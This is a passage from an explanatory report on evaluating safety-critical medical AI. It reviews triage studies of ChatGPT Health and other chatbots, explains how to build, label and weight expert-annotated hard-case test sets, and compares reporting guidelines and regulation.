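| Everyday rewrite | Single letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time free text gave worse results, the reverse of the first study's finding. Asking for a letter answer instead of free text reduced the share of emergencies missed from 50% to 21% for the same everyday messages. Accuracy varied by less than six percentage points across the four formats, but the share of emergencies missed was three times as high in the worst format as in the best.

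Much of the change comes from the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette. When answering with a letter, the models chose D in all 12 runs. In free text, they typically wrote that the case looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones now and be seen today. They also advised going to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to obtain. The judges, instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore contingencies, mostly marked these answers as C.

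The scale has no level for "today", so this plan gets the same score as advice to see a doctor within two days. All the free-text misses were Cs, and in 34 of the 48 answers to emergencies, going to the emergency department depended on something the patient still had to check or report. Such a plan is safer than the 50% suggests if the patient follows it. But the models wrote new answers for each format, so the study cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

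Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internal activity of three small open models to find the source of the format effect. Switching from letter answers to free text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest model and lowered it by 10 and 7 points in the other two, though the 7-point drop could be due to chance. In all three, a simple classifier could predict whether the patient might need emergency care from the model's internal activity while it processed the vignette, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in either format. That information was weaker when the model chose a letter. This suggests that the format mainly affects how these models select an answer, though the experiment doesn't rule out differences earlier in processing.

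### Did the asthma patient need emergency care?

Asthma accounts for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses, so the headline figure depends heavily on whether D was the right label for asthma. The physician who checked the replication's rewrites thought another label was also defensible, since the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The same physician reviewed 24 of the models' free-text answers, chosen to include many difficult cases, and then re-examined 15 that had conflicting labels. In all 15, the physician agreed with at least one of the judges about what the model had literally advised. But the triage level the physician thought was right fell within the original study's acceptable range in only six. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about which level was medically right, rather than what the models had recommended. These are the judgments of one physician, a co-author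 of the replication, on a deliberately difficult sample, so they do not show that the original labels are wrong in general.

The case for D is strongest when the vignette includes measurements. The patient's blood oxygen is 93–94%, carbon dioxide is slightly raised, and peak flow, a measure of how fast the patient can breathe out, is 62% of the patient's personal best. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite US and British guidelines to support treating this combination as impending respiratory failure. The symptoms-only vignette keeps the label D but leaves out all three measurements.

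Removing only that vignette lowers the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed from 52% to 38% (18 of 48). Removing both asthma vignettes lowers it to 16% (5 of 32).

### How well the 52% holds up

The letter format cannot explain all of ChatGPT Health's misses, because ChatGPT Health recognised every textbook emergency in the same format. The six models in the replication also recognised the emergency in all 12 runs of the asthma case with measurements when given the original prompt, whereas ChatGPT Health missed it in 13 of 16.

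Its written explanations also tended to support the letter it chose. In one response to the ketoacidosis patient, it identified "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and noted that the patient was alert and keeping fluids down, then chose C. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider even mild ketoacidosis an emergency. Several asthma responses described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

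Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their 17% with 25% for ChatGPT Health, which missed one of the four emergencies in the reference variants. This comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because it missed the symptoms-only asthma patient in 15 of 16 variants and the reference variant happened to be the exception.

The strongest objection to the 52% figure is that it comes from two patients, one with a disputed label. Peer reviewers also doubted that the prompts resembled real messages and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format makes the scoring reproducible and isolates the effect of details such as race. They acknowledged that they had not tested other wordings and that making the chatbot choose a letter might hide more cautious advice.

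OpenAI made a similar objection. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that it was so far available to only a limited number of people. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives the tool about 40 million daily users. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) instead uses the 40 million figure for people who ask ChatGPT health questions every day.

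It is unclear whether ChatGPT Health would do better or worse in real conversations. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their vignettes were complete and well organised, so it would probably do no better with real patients. A randomised trial by Bean and colleagues gives this view some support. As Ranji describes it in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, language models triaged accurately on their own, but accuracy fell sharply when members of the public supplied the information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues respond that a chatbot can also ask for missing information. They propose a test that lets the chatbot ask questions and gives it scripted answers, which they call the most important missing experiment.

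In January 2026, ChatGPT Health repeatedly underestimated the urgency of an asthma attack that most comparable models recognised when given the same measurements. This evidence does not support the headline claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

### OpenEvidence on the same benchmark

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a system for physicians that looks up medical literature before answering. It missed eight of 64 emergencies (12.5%), all in symptoms-only vignettes. It also judged that 68% of the patients who could stay at home needed more urgent care, compared with 65% for ChatGPT Health.

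OpenEvidence declined to choose a level in 65 responses, all to symptoms-only prompts about patients who could stay at home or wait for a routine appointment. Among vignettes with a single correct level, its accuracy was 71.3% excluding refusals and about 67% counting them as errors. The lower figure is almost the same as ChatGPT Health's 66%, even though ChatGPT Health missed four times as many emergencies. The design effect applies here too, since the emergencies are the same four vignettes.

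### Psychiatric emergencies and 15 chatbots

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of emergencies. It uses 28 combinations of a psychiatric condition and a risk, such as depression and harm to dependent children. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote one vignette at each of four urgency levels similar to those in the ChatGPT Health study, and a psychiatrist checked all 112 vignettes. Another model then turned them into long, complete messages from patients or relatives.

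The 15 chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, and rated all 23 as C. These came from nine of the 28 emergency vignettes, and two vignettes accounted for 12 of the misses. Seven chatbots missed a patient with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe without supervision. Five missed an agitated patient with dementia and acute confusion.

Because the misses clustered this way, the confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 15.9%, about three times as wide as it would be for 415 independent cases. This result is still more informative than the one for ChatGPT Health because it covers 28 different emergencies.

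| | Emergencies missed | C cases rated as emergencies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 28 | 21 of 28 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 28 | 16 of 28 | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 67.9% |
| Grok-4 | 1 of 26 | 7 of 28 | 71.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 of 28 | 2 of 28 | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 28 | 5 of 28 | 49.1% |

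Seven of the 15 chatbots missed no emergencies, including GPT-4o, which had the lowest accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B accounted for 14 of the 23 misses. These two models also sent few of the less urgent patients to emergency care, as expected of a classifier with a high threshold. In 763 of their 786 errors, the chatbots recommended more urgent care than the label indicated.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked patients by urgency about equally well and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. They worked out a correction for each chatbot, such as reading its B as an A, and applied it to newly written messages about the same patients. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68% with no loss of recall for emergencies. The correction might work less well on new patients, because the researchers derived and tested it on the same vignettes.

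The chatbots often identified how badly a patient was doing but chose C because a classic warning sign, such as a suicide plan or violence, was absent. ChatGPT Health had applied similar reasoning to the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences.

Letting the chatbots answer in free text made little difference in this study. When they gave a one-sentence recommendation without seeing the four levels, recall for emergencies was 96.2%, compared with 94.4% in the main test. The scoring rule may have contributed to the free-text result, because the judge classified each answer by the most urgent action it recommended. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had told their judges to ignore contingencies, so the two teams could have labeled the same conditional advice differently.

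The reference standard was again open to dispute. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes independently, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.50, far below the 0.90 among the three physicians in the ChatGPT Health study. The researchers counted a vignette as an emergency if at least 75% of the clinicians rated it D. By that standard, the chatbots missed 35 of 430, or 8.1%. Five of the emergency vignettes had a lower triage level in the original design, and they account for 18 of the 35 misses.

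Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which develops its own health chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings. All 15 models date from March 2026 or earlier, and the researchers tested them without the instructions and safety filters that consumer products such as ChatGPT Health add.

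## Building and using an expert-annotated hard-case set

The test of ChatGPT Health contained too few emergencies to measure recall well, and a random sample of hospital records has the same problem whenever the event is rare. One remedy is a hard-case set, a test set of expert-labeled cases chosen because they are rare, dangerous or easily missed. Evaluators need to choose the cases and annotators carefully, because these choices can change the measured recall by tens of percentage points.

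The work has eight steps:

1. Define the event and the harm of missing it.
2. List the subgroups that matter.
3. Find candidate cases.
4. Have experts annotate them.
5. Check that the set contains enough events.
6. Weight the results if they are meant to describe ordinary patients.
7. Seal the set, so that nobody tunes a model on it.
8. Renew it.

Norén and colleagues examine the problems that rare events cause in pharmacovigilance, the search for side effects of medicines already in use. They discuss three programs that process reports of suspected side effects. One finds reports about pregnancies, another finds duplicate reports of the same case, and the third removes people's names so that organisations can share the reports.

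### Defining the event and listing subgroups

Even a simple event can need different definitions for different uses. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a guide from an international council of medical science organisations, gives the example of duplicate reports. A loose definition is sensible if a person will review each suspected pair, but a stricter one is safer if software will delete duplicates automatically. Annotators therefore need written guidance on what counts as an event and what the label is for.

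The guideline should also grade the harm of a miss. If the name-removal program misses a full name, a stranger may be able to identify the patient, but missed initials may not identify anyone. Writing down the grades in advance keeps evaluators from deciding afterwards that the misses they found were harmless.

The subgroups should reflect differences in how the data arrive as well as differences between patients. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Pregnancy algorithm* reports that the pregnancy program finds 75% of all pregnancy cases in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of side-effect reports, but 91% of those that arrive in a standard electronic format called E2B. Recall for the other formats must therefore be below 75%, and those formats must hold at least 18% of the pregnancy cases, because 91% of the remaining 82% already comes to 75%. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025)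 aimed for more consistent performance across countries with the duplicate detector in *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*. A single recall figure would not show differences between countries either. Error audits and clustering, which exposed the chest-drain problem, can add subgroups that nobody thought to list.

### Random samples and searches

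A random sample contains the same mix of easy and hard events as ordinary practice, apart from chance variation. But when events are rare, annotators must read many reports to find a few. To test the name-removal program, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024), in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, had annotators read 5,042 randomly chosen reports from the UK's Yellow Card scheme. Only 71 contained a name. Random sampling is impractical for duplicates, because CIOMS calculates that if a tenth of the reports in a database of one million have a duplicate, only one random pair in 10 million will be a match.

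Searching for likely events gives a much higher yield than random sampling. Meldau and colleagues did this for part of their training data. One program looked for words similar to common names. It handled initials poorly, so they added a search for phrases that often surround a name. Of the 467 reports they annotated, 299 (64%) contained a name, compared with 1.4% in the random sample. Only five reports appeared in both searches, so either search alone would have produced a very different collection.

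A set built by searching can still leave out whole kinds of event. If names were as common in the 74,731 reports available for training as in the random sample, about 1,050 of those reports contained a name, and the annotated collection included fewer than a third of them. CIOMS warns that search rules may miss the same events that the model tends to miss, which makes the model's recall look too high. Meldau and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their test set random.

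When a random test set would cost too much, evaluators can search for cases using several sources that have little in common, such as later diagnoses, laboratory results, words in the clinical notes and staff incident reports. They should also annotate a random sample of the cases that none of these sources picked out. The study of heart tracings had no such sample, so there was no way to count the arrhythmias that both readers had missed.

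Another option is to exclude groups that rarely have the event. For one of the samples used to test the pregnancy program, the evaluators left out adult men and everyone aged 45 or over. This filter didn't use the program's output, so it should distort recall less than a search that resembles the program, although it misses the occasional pregnancy in someone 45 or older.

### Cases that earlier models failed

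A quick way to collect hard cases is to run an existing model and keep the events it misses. However, comparisons on this set will be misleading if they include the same model.

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, are tested on 1,000 events. Each finds 95% of the 900 easy events and 30% of the 100 hard ones, for a recall of 88.5%. Within each group, their misses are independent. A misses 45 easy events and 70 hard ones, and the evaluators make a test set from these 115, so A's recall on it is zero. B finds about 43 of the easy events and 21 of the hard ones, a recall of 55%, and seems far better than A.

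The set is also easier than it looks, because 45 of its 115 events are easy cases that A happened to miss. If A's errors came from random variation between runs, as a chatbot's may, A would score about 55% on a second attempt. A third model that shares A's weaknesses would score lower than B on this set even if it and B had the same overall recall, so the set partly measures how much a model differs from A.

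HealthBench Hard, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 1,000 of the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, chosen because leading models of the time did poorly on them. A newer model may score higher than the older ones partly because the older models' failures helped determine which conversations were included. An evaluator should find out which models were used in the selection before comparing scores, and check whether any difference also appears on all 5,000 conversations.

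Failures can still guide the search for hard cases. Evaluators can look for failures in models they will never compare, or sample suspected failures more heavily while giving every other case some chance of selection. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, which tested whether AI systems recommend anything unsafe on the way to a diagnosis, as a patient's record unfolds day by day. A language model first rated 1,289 sequences of decisions. The researchers then drew 300 for clinicians to rate, sampling more heavily from the groups the model had flagged, and recorded each sequence's chance of selection.

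The language model had labeled 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe. Based on the clinicians' ratings, weighted to represent all the sequences, the rate was 23.5%. The model was useful for finding candidates, but accepting its labels would have more than doubled the estimated rate of unsafe decisions.

### Blind and independent labels

Annotators who can see a model's answer may shift their labels towards it, which makes the model look better than it is. CIOMS prefers annotators who do not know which model is being tested, and suggests that several people label at least some of the same data.

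Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, tested an AI system that answers questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Before the system ran, two oncologists independently answered each of 500 questions using the patient's records. They agreed on 65.2% of the questions. A senior haematologist settled a further 28.6%, and the researchers excluded the remaining 6.2%.

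Excluding disputed cases gives a cleaner reference standard but can remove the hardest cases from the test. The system matched the experts on 79.6% of the 469 questions that remained. If it had failed on all 31 excluded questions, agreement would have been 74.7%. The effect could be much larger in a hard-case set, where events are few and often ambiguous.

Adjudication can also be limited to serious disagreements. In Chen and colleagues' study, three annotators scored the potential harm of each decision from 0 to 3, and the middle score became the label. A senior physician took over when the scores differed by two points or more, when the annotators were as far apart as possible on the decision's clinical validity, or when one of them disputed a critical action. The senior physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the other decisions to check that this rule was not missing serious mistakes.

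A final label can hide disagreement among annotators. In a pilot, ten of Chen and colleagues' annotators rated the same 50 decisions, and their agreement on which ones could cause moderate or severe harm was barely better than chance (kappa 0.16). A different panel might have reported a very different rate of unsafe decisions. Evaluators should therefore keep every original label alongside the adjudicated one, so that they can calculate recall separately for events on which all the annotators agreed and events on which they disagreed.

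They should also record the reason for each disagreement. In the myeloma study, 39.2% of the adjudicated disagreements were between equivalent answers, 36.4% made no clinical difference, and only 8.4% were clinically significant. Low agreement may mean that the guideline is vague about wording, which a revision can fix, or that doctors disagree about medicine.

### Agreement when events are rare

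Overall agreement has the same weakness as accuracy. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 cases and each marks ten as events:

| | Second annotator: event | Second annotator: no event |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: event | 4 | 6 |
| First annotator: no event | 6 | 984 |

They agree on 988 cases, or 98.8%. But two people who each marked 1% of the cases at random would agree on about 98.0%. Positive agreement ignores the cases that both left unmarked:

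positive agreement = 2 × events marked by both ÷ (events marked by the first + events marked by the second)

Positive agreement here is 2 × 4 ÷ (10 + 10), or 40%. This is the F1 score one annotator would get if the other's labels were the reference standard. Kappa is also low, at 0.39.

Real data show the same pattern. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn hospital discharge summaries into timelines, and compared an AI judge's verdicts on the timeline entries with clinicians'. Only 3.96% of the 15,891 entries were wrong. Agreement was 0.986 on correct entries and 0.669 on errors. Kappa was 0.655, while Gwet's AC1, an alternative that is less sensitive to rarity, was 0.972.

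Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower kappa (0.669) to the rarity of errors. That explains part of it, but the kappa also reflects a real weakness in the judge. The published figures imply that the judge overlooked roughly three in ten errors, although it agreed with the clinicians on about 97% of all entries. When it checked written summaries instead, human reviewers upheld only 39 of the 262 errors it flagged. Evaluators who rely on such a judge to label rare events first need to know its recall and precision on those events.

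### How label errors distort recall

When events are rare, wrongly labelling even a small share of non-events as events can make measured recall much too low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are events, and annotators recognise all of them but also mark 1% of the other 9,900 cases as events. The reference standard then contains 199 labelled events, 99 of them false. A perfect model flags only the 100 real events, so its measured recall is 100 ÷ 199, or about 50%.

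If p is prevalence and e is the share of event-free cases wrongly marked as events, a perfect model's measured recall is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × e)

Cutting e to 0.1% raises the result to 91%. In a set where half the cases are events, the result is 99% even when e is 1%, because each real event comes with far fewer event-free cases that could be mislabeled. This kind of error affects a hard-case set with many events less than it affects a random sample.

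Events that annotators miss lower the measured precision of a model that detects them. If annotators overlook ten of 100 events, a perfect model still flags those ten, and the evaluation counts them as false alarms. Its measured recall stays at 100%. A worse model that misses the same ten events receives no penalty for them.

When events are rare, the easiest way to catch cases wrongly marked as events is to have another expert re-read every marked case. In the example, that means re-reading 199 cases instead of 10,000. Finding overlooked events takes more work because they are scattered among thousands of unmarked cases. Re-reading a random sample of the unmarked cases gives a rough estimate of how common overlooked events are.

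Evaluators should check labels that agree with the model as well as those that disagree. In Moll and colleagues' study, a haematologist reviewed 115 answers in which the AI system differed from the reference standard and found that the system was right and the annotation wrong in 11. Correcting only those labels would raise the system's score by up to 2.3 percentage points. Some of the 354 labels that matched the system's answers could also be wrong, and correcting those would lower its score. A fair review includes a random sample of both groups and hides the system's answer from the reviewer.

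### How many events are enough

The number of events in the test set limits how precisely it can measure recall. If a model finds 18 of 20 events, its measured recall is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Any true recall in that range is reasonably compatible with the result. A model with a true recall of 68% would find 18 or more of the 20 events only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true recall of 99% would find 18 or fewer about as rarely.

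A model that finds every event in the set may still miss others. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, its chance of finding all n events is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives about 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three. If the model misses none of 60 events, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 5%.

| Events in the set | 95% interval for recall if the model finds 90% | Upper limit on the miss rate if it finds all | Random cases needed at 1% prevalence |
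|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% to 99% | 15% | 2,000 |
| 50 | 78% to 97% | 6% | 5,000 |
| 60 | 79% to 96% | 5% | 6,000 |
| 100 | 82% to 95% | 3% | 10,000 |
| 200 | 85% to 94% | 1.5% | 20,000 |

These numbers apply to each subgroup that the evaluator wants to report separately. Getting 60 events in each of five subgroups takes 300 events, or at least 30,000 random cases at 1% prevalence. The calculation also assumes that patients are independent, and 16 versions of one vignette add much less information than 16 different people.

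Building a targeted set can take far less expert time than annotating a random sample. Physicians spent 1,772 hours checking 1,869 candidate cases for *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026), a medical test built from published case reports. That is about 57 minutes per case, though each case had several questions, so many other tasks would go faster. At that pace, annotating 6,000 random cases would take about 5,700 hours, while annotating 60 events and 60 look-alikes would take about 114 hours, plus the time spent finding them.

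Even a careful study can end up with few events. Annotators read more than 5,000 reports, but only 71 test reports contained a name. The name-removal program caught every name in 58 of those 71, a recall of 82% with an interval from 71% to 90%.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

Recall on a hard-case set describes only that set, so evaluators have to correct for how its cases were selected to estimate recall among ordinary patients. They weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection, so a case with a one-in-20 chance stands for 20 similar cases.

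Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, and a search flags 500 of them as possible events. Annotators read half of the flagged records and a twentieth of the rest:

| | Flagged by the search | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 500 | 9,500 |
| Records annotated | 250 | 475 |
| Weight of each | 2 | 20 |
| Events among those annotated | 40 | 3 |
| Events that the model found | 36 | 1 |
| Weighted events | 80 | 60 |
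| Weighted events found | 72 | 20 |

Without weights, the model found 37 of 43 events, a recall of 86%. With weights, it found 92 of 140, or 66%. The unweighted recall is higher because the search collected mostly events that the model also found easily, and so it undercounts the many events that the search missed.

The weighted figure is closer to the truth on average but much less stable. Weighted recall would be 51% if the model had found none of the three unflagged events and 80% if it had found two. Annotating more unflagged records would reduce this uncertainty. In Chen and colleagues' study, clinicians rated 120 sequences from one hospital. Among those that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, a weighted 55.2% (interval 43% to 67%) had passed through a potentially harmful decision.

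Weighting also brings back the problem of label errors. One unflagged record that an annotator wrongly marks as an event counts as 20 missed events and lowers the example's recall from 66% to 58%. If annotators made this mistake on 1% of the unflagged records, about five, recall would fall to 38%. Events from the lightly sampled group therefore need the most careful second reading.

Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of being selected. For example, a set made only of events that model A missed can't be used to estimate A's recall, because it includes none of the events A found. Adding events to a test set also inflates precision. To measure precision directly, CIOMS suggests running the model on a random sample and having experts check every alarm. The resulting labels can't be used to measure recall, and a new version of the model would need at least some new labels.

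### Examining single cases

Norén and colleagues recommend supplementing the statistics with a structured examination of individual cases. The evaluation of the name-removal program did this for the 13 reports with a missed name. A domain expert who did not know the program's detailed design judged each report using written rules. The missed text was enough to identify a person in one report, and could do so in combination with the rest of the report in two others. Identification was unlikely in the remaining ten.

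The review is more informative about harm than a recall of 82%, but the program's safety remains uncertain. One directly identifying miss among 71 reports with names is compatible with a true rate of such misses from 0.04% to 7.6%. The review also exposed doubtful labels. In three of the 13 reports, the missed "name" may not have been a name, as in "Person A".

The expert then examined reports from which the program had removed something that was not a name. To avoid hindsight bias, the expert first judged whether clinically relevant information seemed to be missing with the words blacked out, then judged again after seeing them. Relevant information seemed to be missing from 22% of these reports on the first reading and 20% on the second. Overall, the program removed relevant information from about one report in 160.

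CIOMS explains why the content of an error matters. A name left in place after "Mr" looks like a trivial failure and may destroy users' trust, even if overall recall is excellent. An expert may be unable to tell whether "AF" is a person's initials or short for atrial fibrillation. CIOMS also recommends reading cases that the model got right, to see whether any were difficult, and cases on which two models differ.

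The reviewer can fill in the same short form for every event the classifier missed and for a sample of those it detected. The form would record whether the label is right, whether a competent clinician would have recognised the event from the same information, how much harm missing it could cause, and what was unusual about the case. The detected events are included because a feature that appears in most of the misses may be just as common among them.

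### Choosing a threshold and sealing the set

Evaluators need one set of cases for choosing the threshold and another for the final test. If they lower the threshold until the model catches all 20 events in a set, the measured recall on that set is 100% even for a poor model. The threshold is then the lowest of the 20 scores. A new event of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 positions around those scores, so it has a one-in-21 chance of scoring below the threshold. The expected recall on new events is therefore about 95%, with a one-in-20 chance that the true recall is below 86%.

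The data used to choose the threshold should resemble the cases the model will classify. Meldau and colleagues kept their test reports separate, but chose the threshold using hospital discharge summaries, which differ from side-effect reports in content and style. Recall was 94% for words of more than three letters and 75% for shorter ones, such as initials. A threshold chosen on side-effect reports might have balanced false positives and false negatives differently.

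Sealing means that developers finalise the model and all its settings before they see the test cases. This conflicts with examining individual errors, because a developer who reads the missed cases can train the next version on them. That version may then recognise those patients without being any better at recognising others like them. One solution is to divide the set at random, open one part for error analysis and keep the other closed. Alternatively, reviewers can describe the kinds of failure they saw, such as small pneumothoraces with no drain, without sharing the cases.

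Public cases can also enter a model's training data by accident. Wang and colleagues tested language models on case reports from different periods. GPT-5 scored 45.0% on cases from before its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ended, and almost 10 percentage points lower on later ones. Memorised cases may explain some of this drop, but new treatments and differences in difficulty could also contribute, and the comparison does not separate these causes.

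The researchers therefore plan to update LiveClin with new case reports twice a year. A hospital can renew its set with cases from its own recent patients, which also keeps the set current with new scanners, treatments and definitions. It should select and annotate the new cases in the same way as the old ones, and run the current model on both sets before retiring the old set. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a fall in recall comes from a worse model or a harder test.

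### Letting a model abstain

Some classifiers can abstain and refer a case to a clinician. This may be the safest way to handle a hard case, but it makes recall easy to misread. Suppose a model classifies 60 of 100 events, correctly flags 57 of them and abstains on the other 40. Its recall is 95% on the events it classified, but only 57% on all events. If clinicians recognise 32 of the 40 referred events, combined recall is 89%. A hospital needs all three figures, and measuring the last requires testing the clinicians as well as the model.

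Abstention cannot rescue a model that is hardly ever right. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, explain the limit in a study of programs that suggest a diagnosis for patients with rare diseases. If a program's first suggestion is correct in a share p of all cases, and it answers only a share c, then

accuracy on answered cases ≤ p ÷ c

If a program's suggestions are correct in 46 of 1,000 cases and it answers 100 of those cases, it can be right on at most 46 of them. Its accuracy on the cases it answers therefore cannot exceed 46%, even if it perfectly identifies which suggestions are correct.

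The example matches their results. They tested the programs on 2,000 real patient records and separately examined diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. On these, eight small language models put the correct diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of cases, compared with around 40% for less rare diseases. Even perfect confidence scores could not make these models right half the time while answering a tenth of the cases. Larger models were correct in 15.8% to 22.4% of cases, which makes that target possible, but they would still need a good way to choose which cases to answer.

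The choice of confidence score also matters. Exomiser, a program that compares a patient's symptoms with known disease profiles, put the right answer first in 13.3% of the very rare cases. The gap between its highest and second-highest scores was a better guide to when it was right than the highest score alone, which was unreliable. In the 10% of cases with the largest gap, its accuracy was 29.0%. This may be because some patients' records raise the scores of every candidate disease, and subtracting one score from another cancels this effect.

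The gap can be worse than the other signal at detecting that no candidate is right. Jiang and colleagues found this in separate tests on scientific articles and biomedical terms, where they removed the correct answer from some of the lists. The gap did worse because subtracting scores discards evidence of how well the list as a whole fits the case. They also prove that, without known diagnoses, no one can tell from the scores which signal will work better. A hospital that wants its model to abstain safely therefore needs one set of labelled cases to choose the rule and a separate set to test it.

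## Reporting the results for safety-critical models

A hospital deciding whether to use a classifier usually has to rely on a published article or the manufacturer's documents. To judge whether the classifier is safe, hospital staff need to know how many events the test contained, who labelled them, how the evaluators chose the cases and the threshold, and how many false alarms the classifier raised at the reported recall. They also need the recall for each dangerous subgroup and a description of the events the classifier missed. Current guidelines cover most of these items but are weakest on the last two.

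### Reporting guidelines and regulation

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) lists what researchers should report when they develop or test a model that predicts a diagnosis or an outcome. The *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* by Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) does the same for studies of medical images. *PROBAST+AI* by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) gives readers questions for judging whether a study's methods could have biased its results.

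| | TRIPOD+AI | CLAIM, 2024 update | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroups | Performance "for any key subgroups (eg, sociodemographic)" | No separate item | No separate question |
| Reference standard | Definition, assessors' qualifications, blinding | Method, rationale, annotators, instructions, agreement between annotators | Was the definition appropriate, and were assessors unaware of the model's inputs? |
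| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals | Confidence intervals or standard deviations | Was the sample large enough? |
| Threshold | How developers chose it | No separate item | No separate question |
| Errors | No item | "Failure analysis of incorrectly classified cases" | No question |

A study can follow these checklists and still omit the information a hospital most needs. Because TRIPOD+AI gives sociodemographic groups as its example of subgroups, a chest X-ray study could report results by age and sex without separating patients with a chest drain from those without one. TRIPOD+AI's item on thresholds applies only to studies that develop a model, so a team testing somebody else's model, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis alert, would not have to justify the threshold.

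A study that reports only a hard-case set would do badly on PROBAST+AI, which includes a question about whether the choice of participants produced a representative dataset. Estimating ordinary performance requires a representative dataset, so a study needs an ordinary sample as well as a hard-case set. Another question is whether experts assessed the outcome without using the model's inputs. Read literally, this counts against any study in which radiologists label the same X-rays that the model analyses. Later scans or the patient's eventual outcome would give a more independent label.

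A fourth guideline, STARD-AI, appeared in 2025 and covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* reports that STARD-AI emphasizes where the data came from, how experts annotated them, external testing and fairness. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* warns that STARD-AI's length may discourage researchers from using it.

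TRIPOD+AI, CLAIM and PROBAST+AI do not require a study to include enough rare, dangerous cases to measure recall on them, or to describe every dangerous event that the model missed. CLAIM comes closest with its failure analysis item, but its wording lets researchers choose which errors to discuss. None of the three requires researchers to say who decided how many misses were acceptable. Norén and colleagues offer a separate checklist for organisations that buy or develop models for rare events.

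The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to tell users how accurate a system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices published in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that manufacturers report results by subgroup with confidence intervals and explain how they established the reference standard. Neither text sets a minimum recall. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, note that validation in the context of the AI Act mainly means confirming before deployment that a system performs as expected. They argue for a stricter test, on data from institutions that contributed no training data.

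### What published studies leave out

Researchers often omit even what the guidelines ask for. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines earlier assessments of 421 imaging studies against the first version of CLAIM, from 2020. The typical study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. Failure analysis and measures of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, were each missing from at least half of the studies. Some of the studies predate the checklist, but compliance did not trend upward after 2020 either.

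When researchers say they followed the CLAIM checklist, their statement is weak evidence that they did. According to the European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*, one review found that 59% of the articles that claimed some adherence offered no proof. When the reviewers checked claims item by item, an average of 81% were valid.

Marconi and Cabitza searched nine leading medical informatics journals for articles on machine learning published from 2010 to 2023. Only 3.7% mentioned external validation and 0.3% mentioned quantifying uncertainty. These figures probably underestimate how many articles did either, because the search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords, and its terms for uncertainty would not have matched an article with ordinary confidence intervals.

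### Net benefit

Evaluators also have to choose which measures to report. Suppose the invented classifier from the opening example is used to detect internal bleeding after surgery. It monitors 10,000 patients for an average of four days each, or 40,000 patient-days, and 100 of the patients bleed. Twenty of those 100 take beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and can hide the fast pulse that often warns of bleeding. The classifier flags only 4 of these 20 patients' bleeds, compared with 76 of the other 80, and it raises 99 false alarms.

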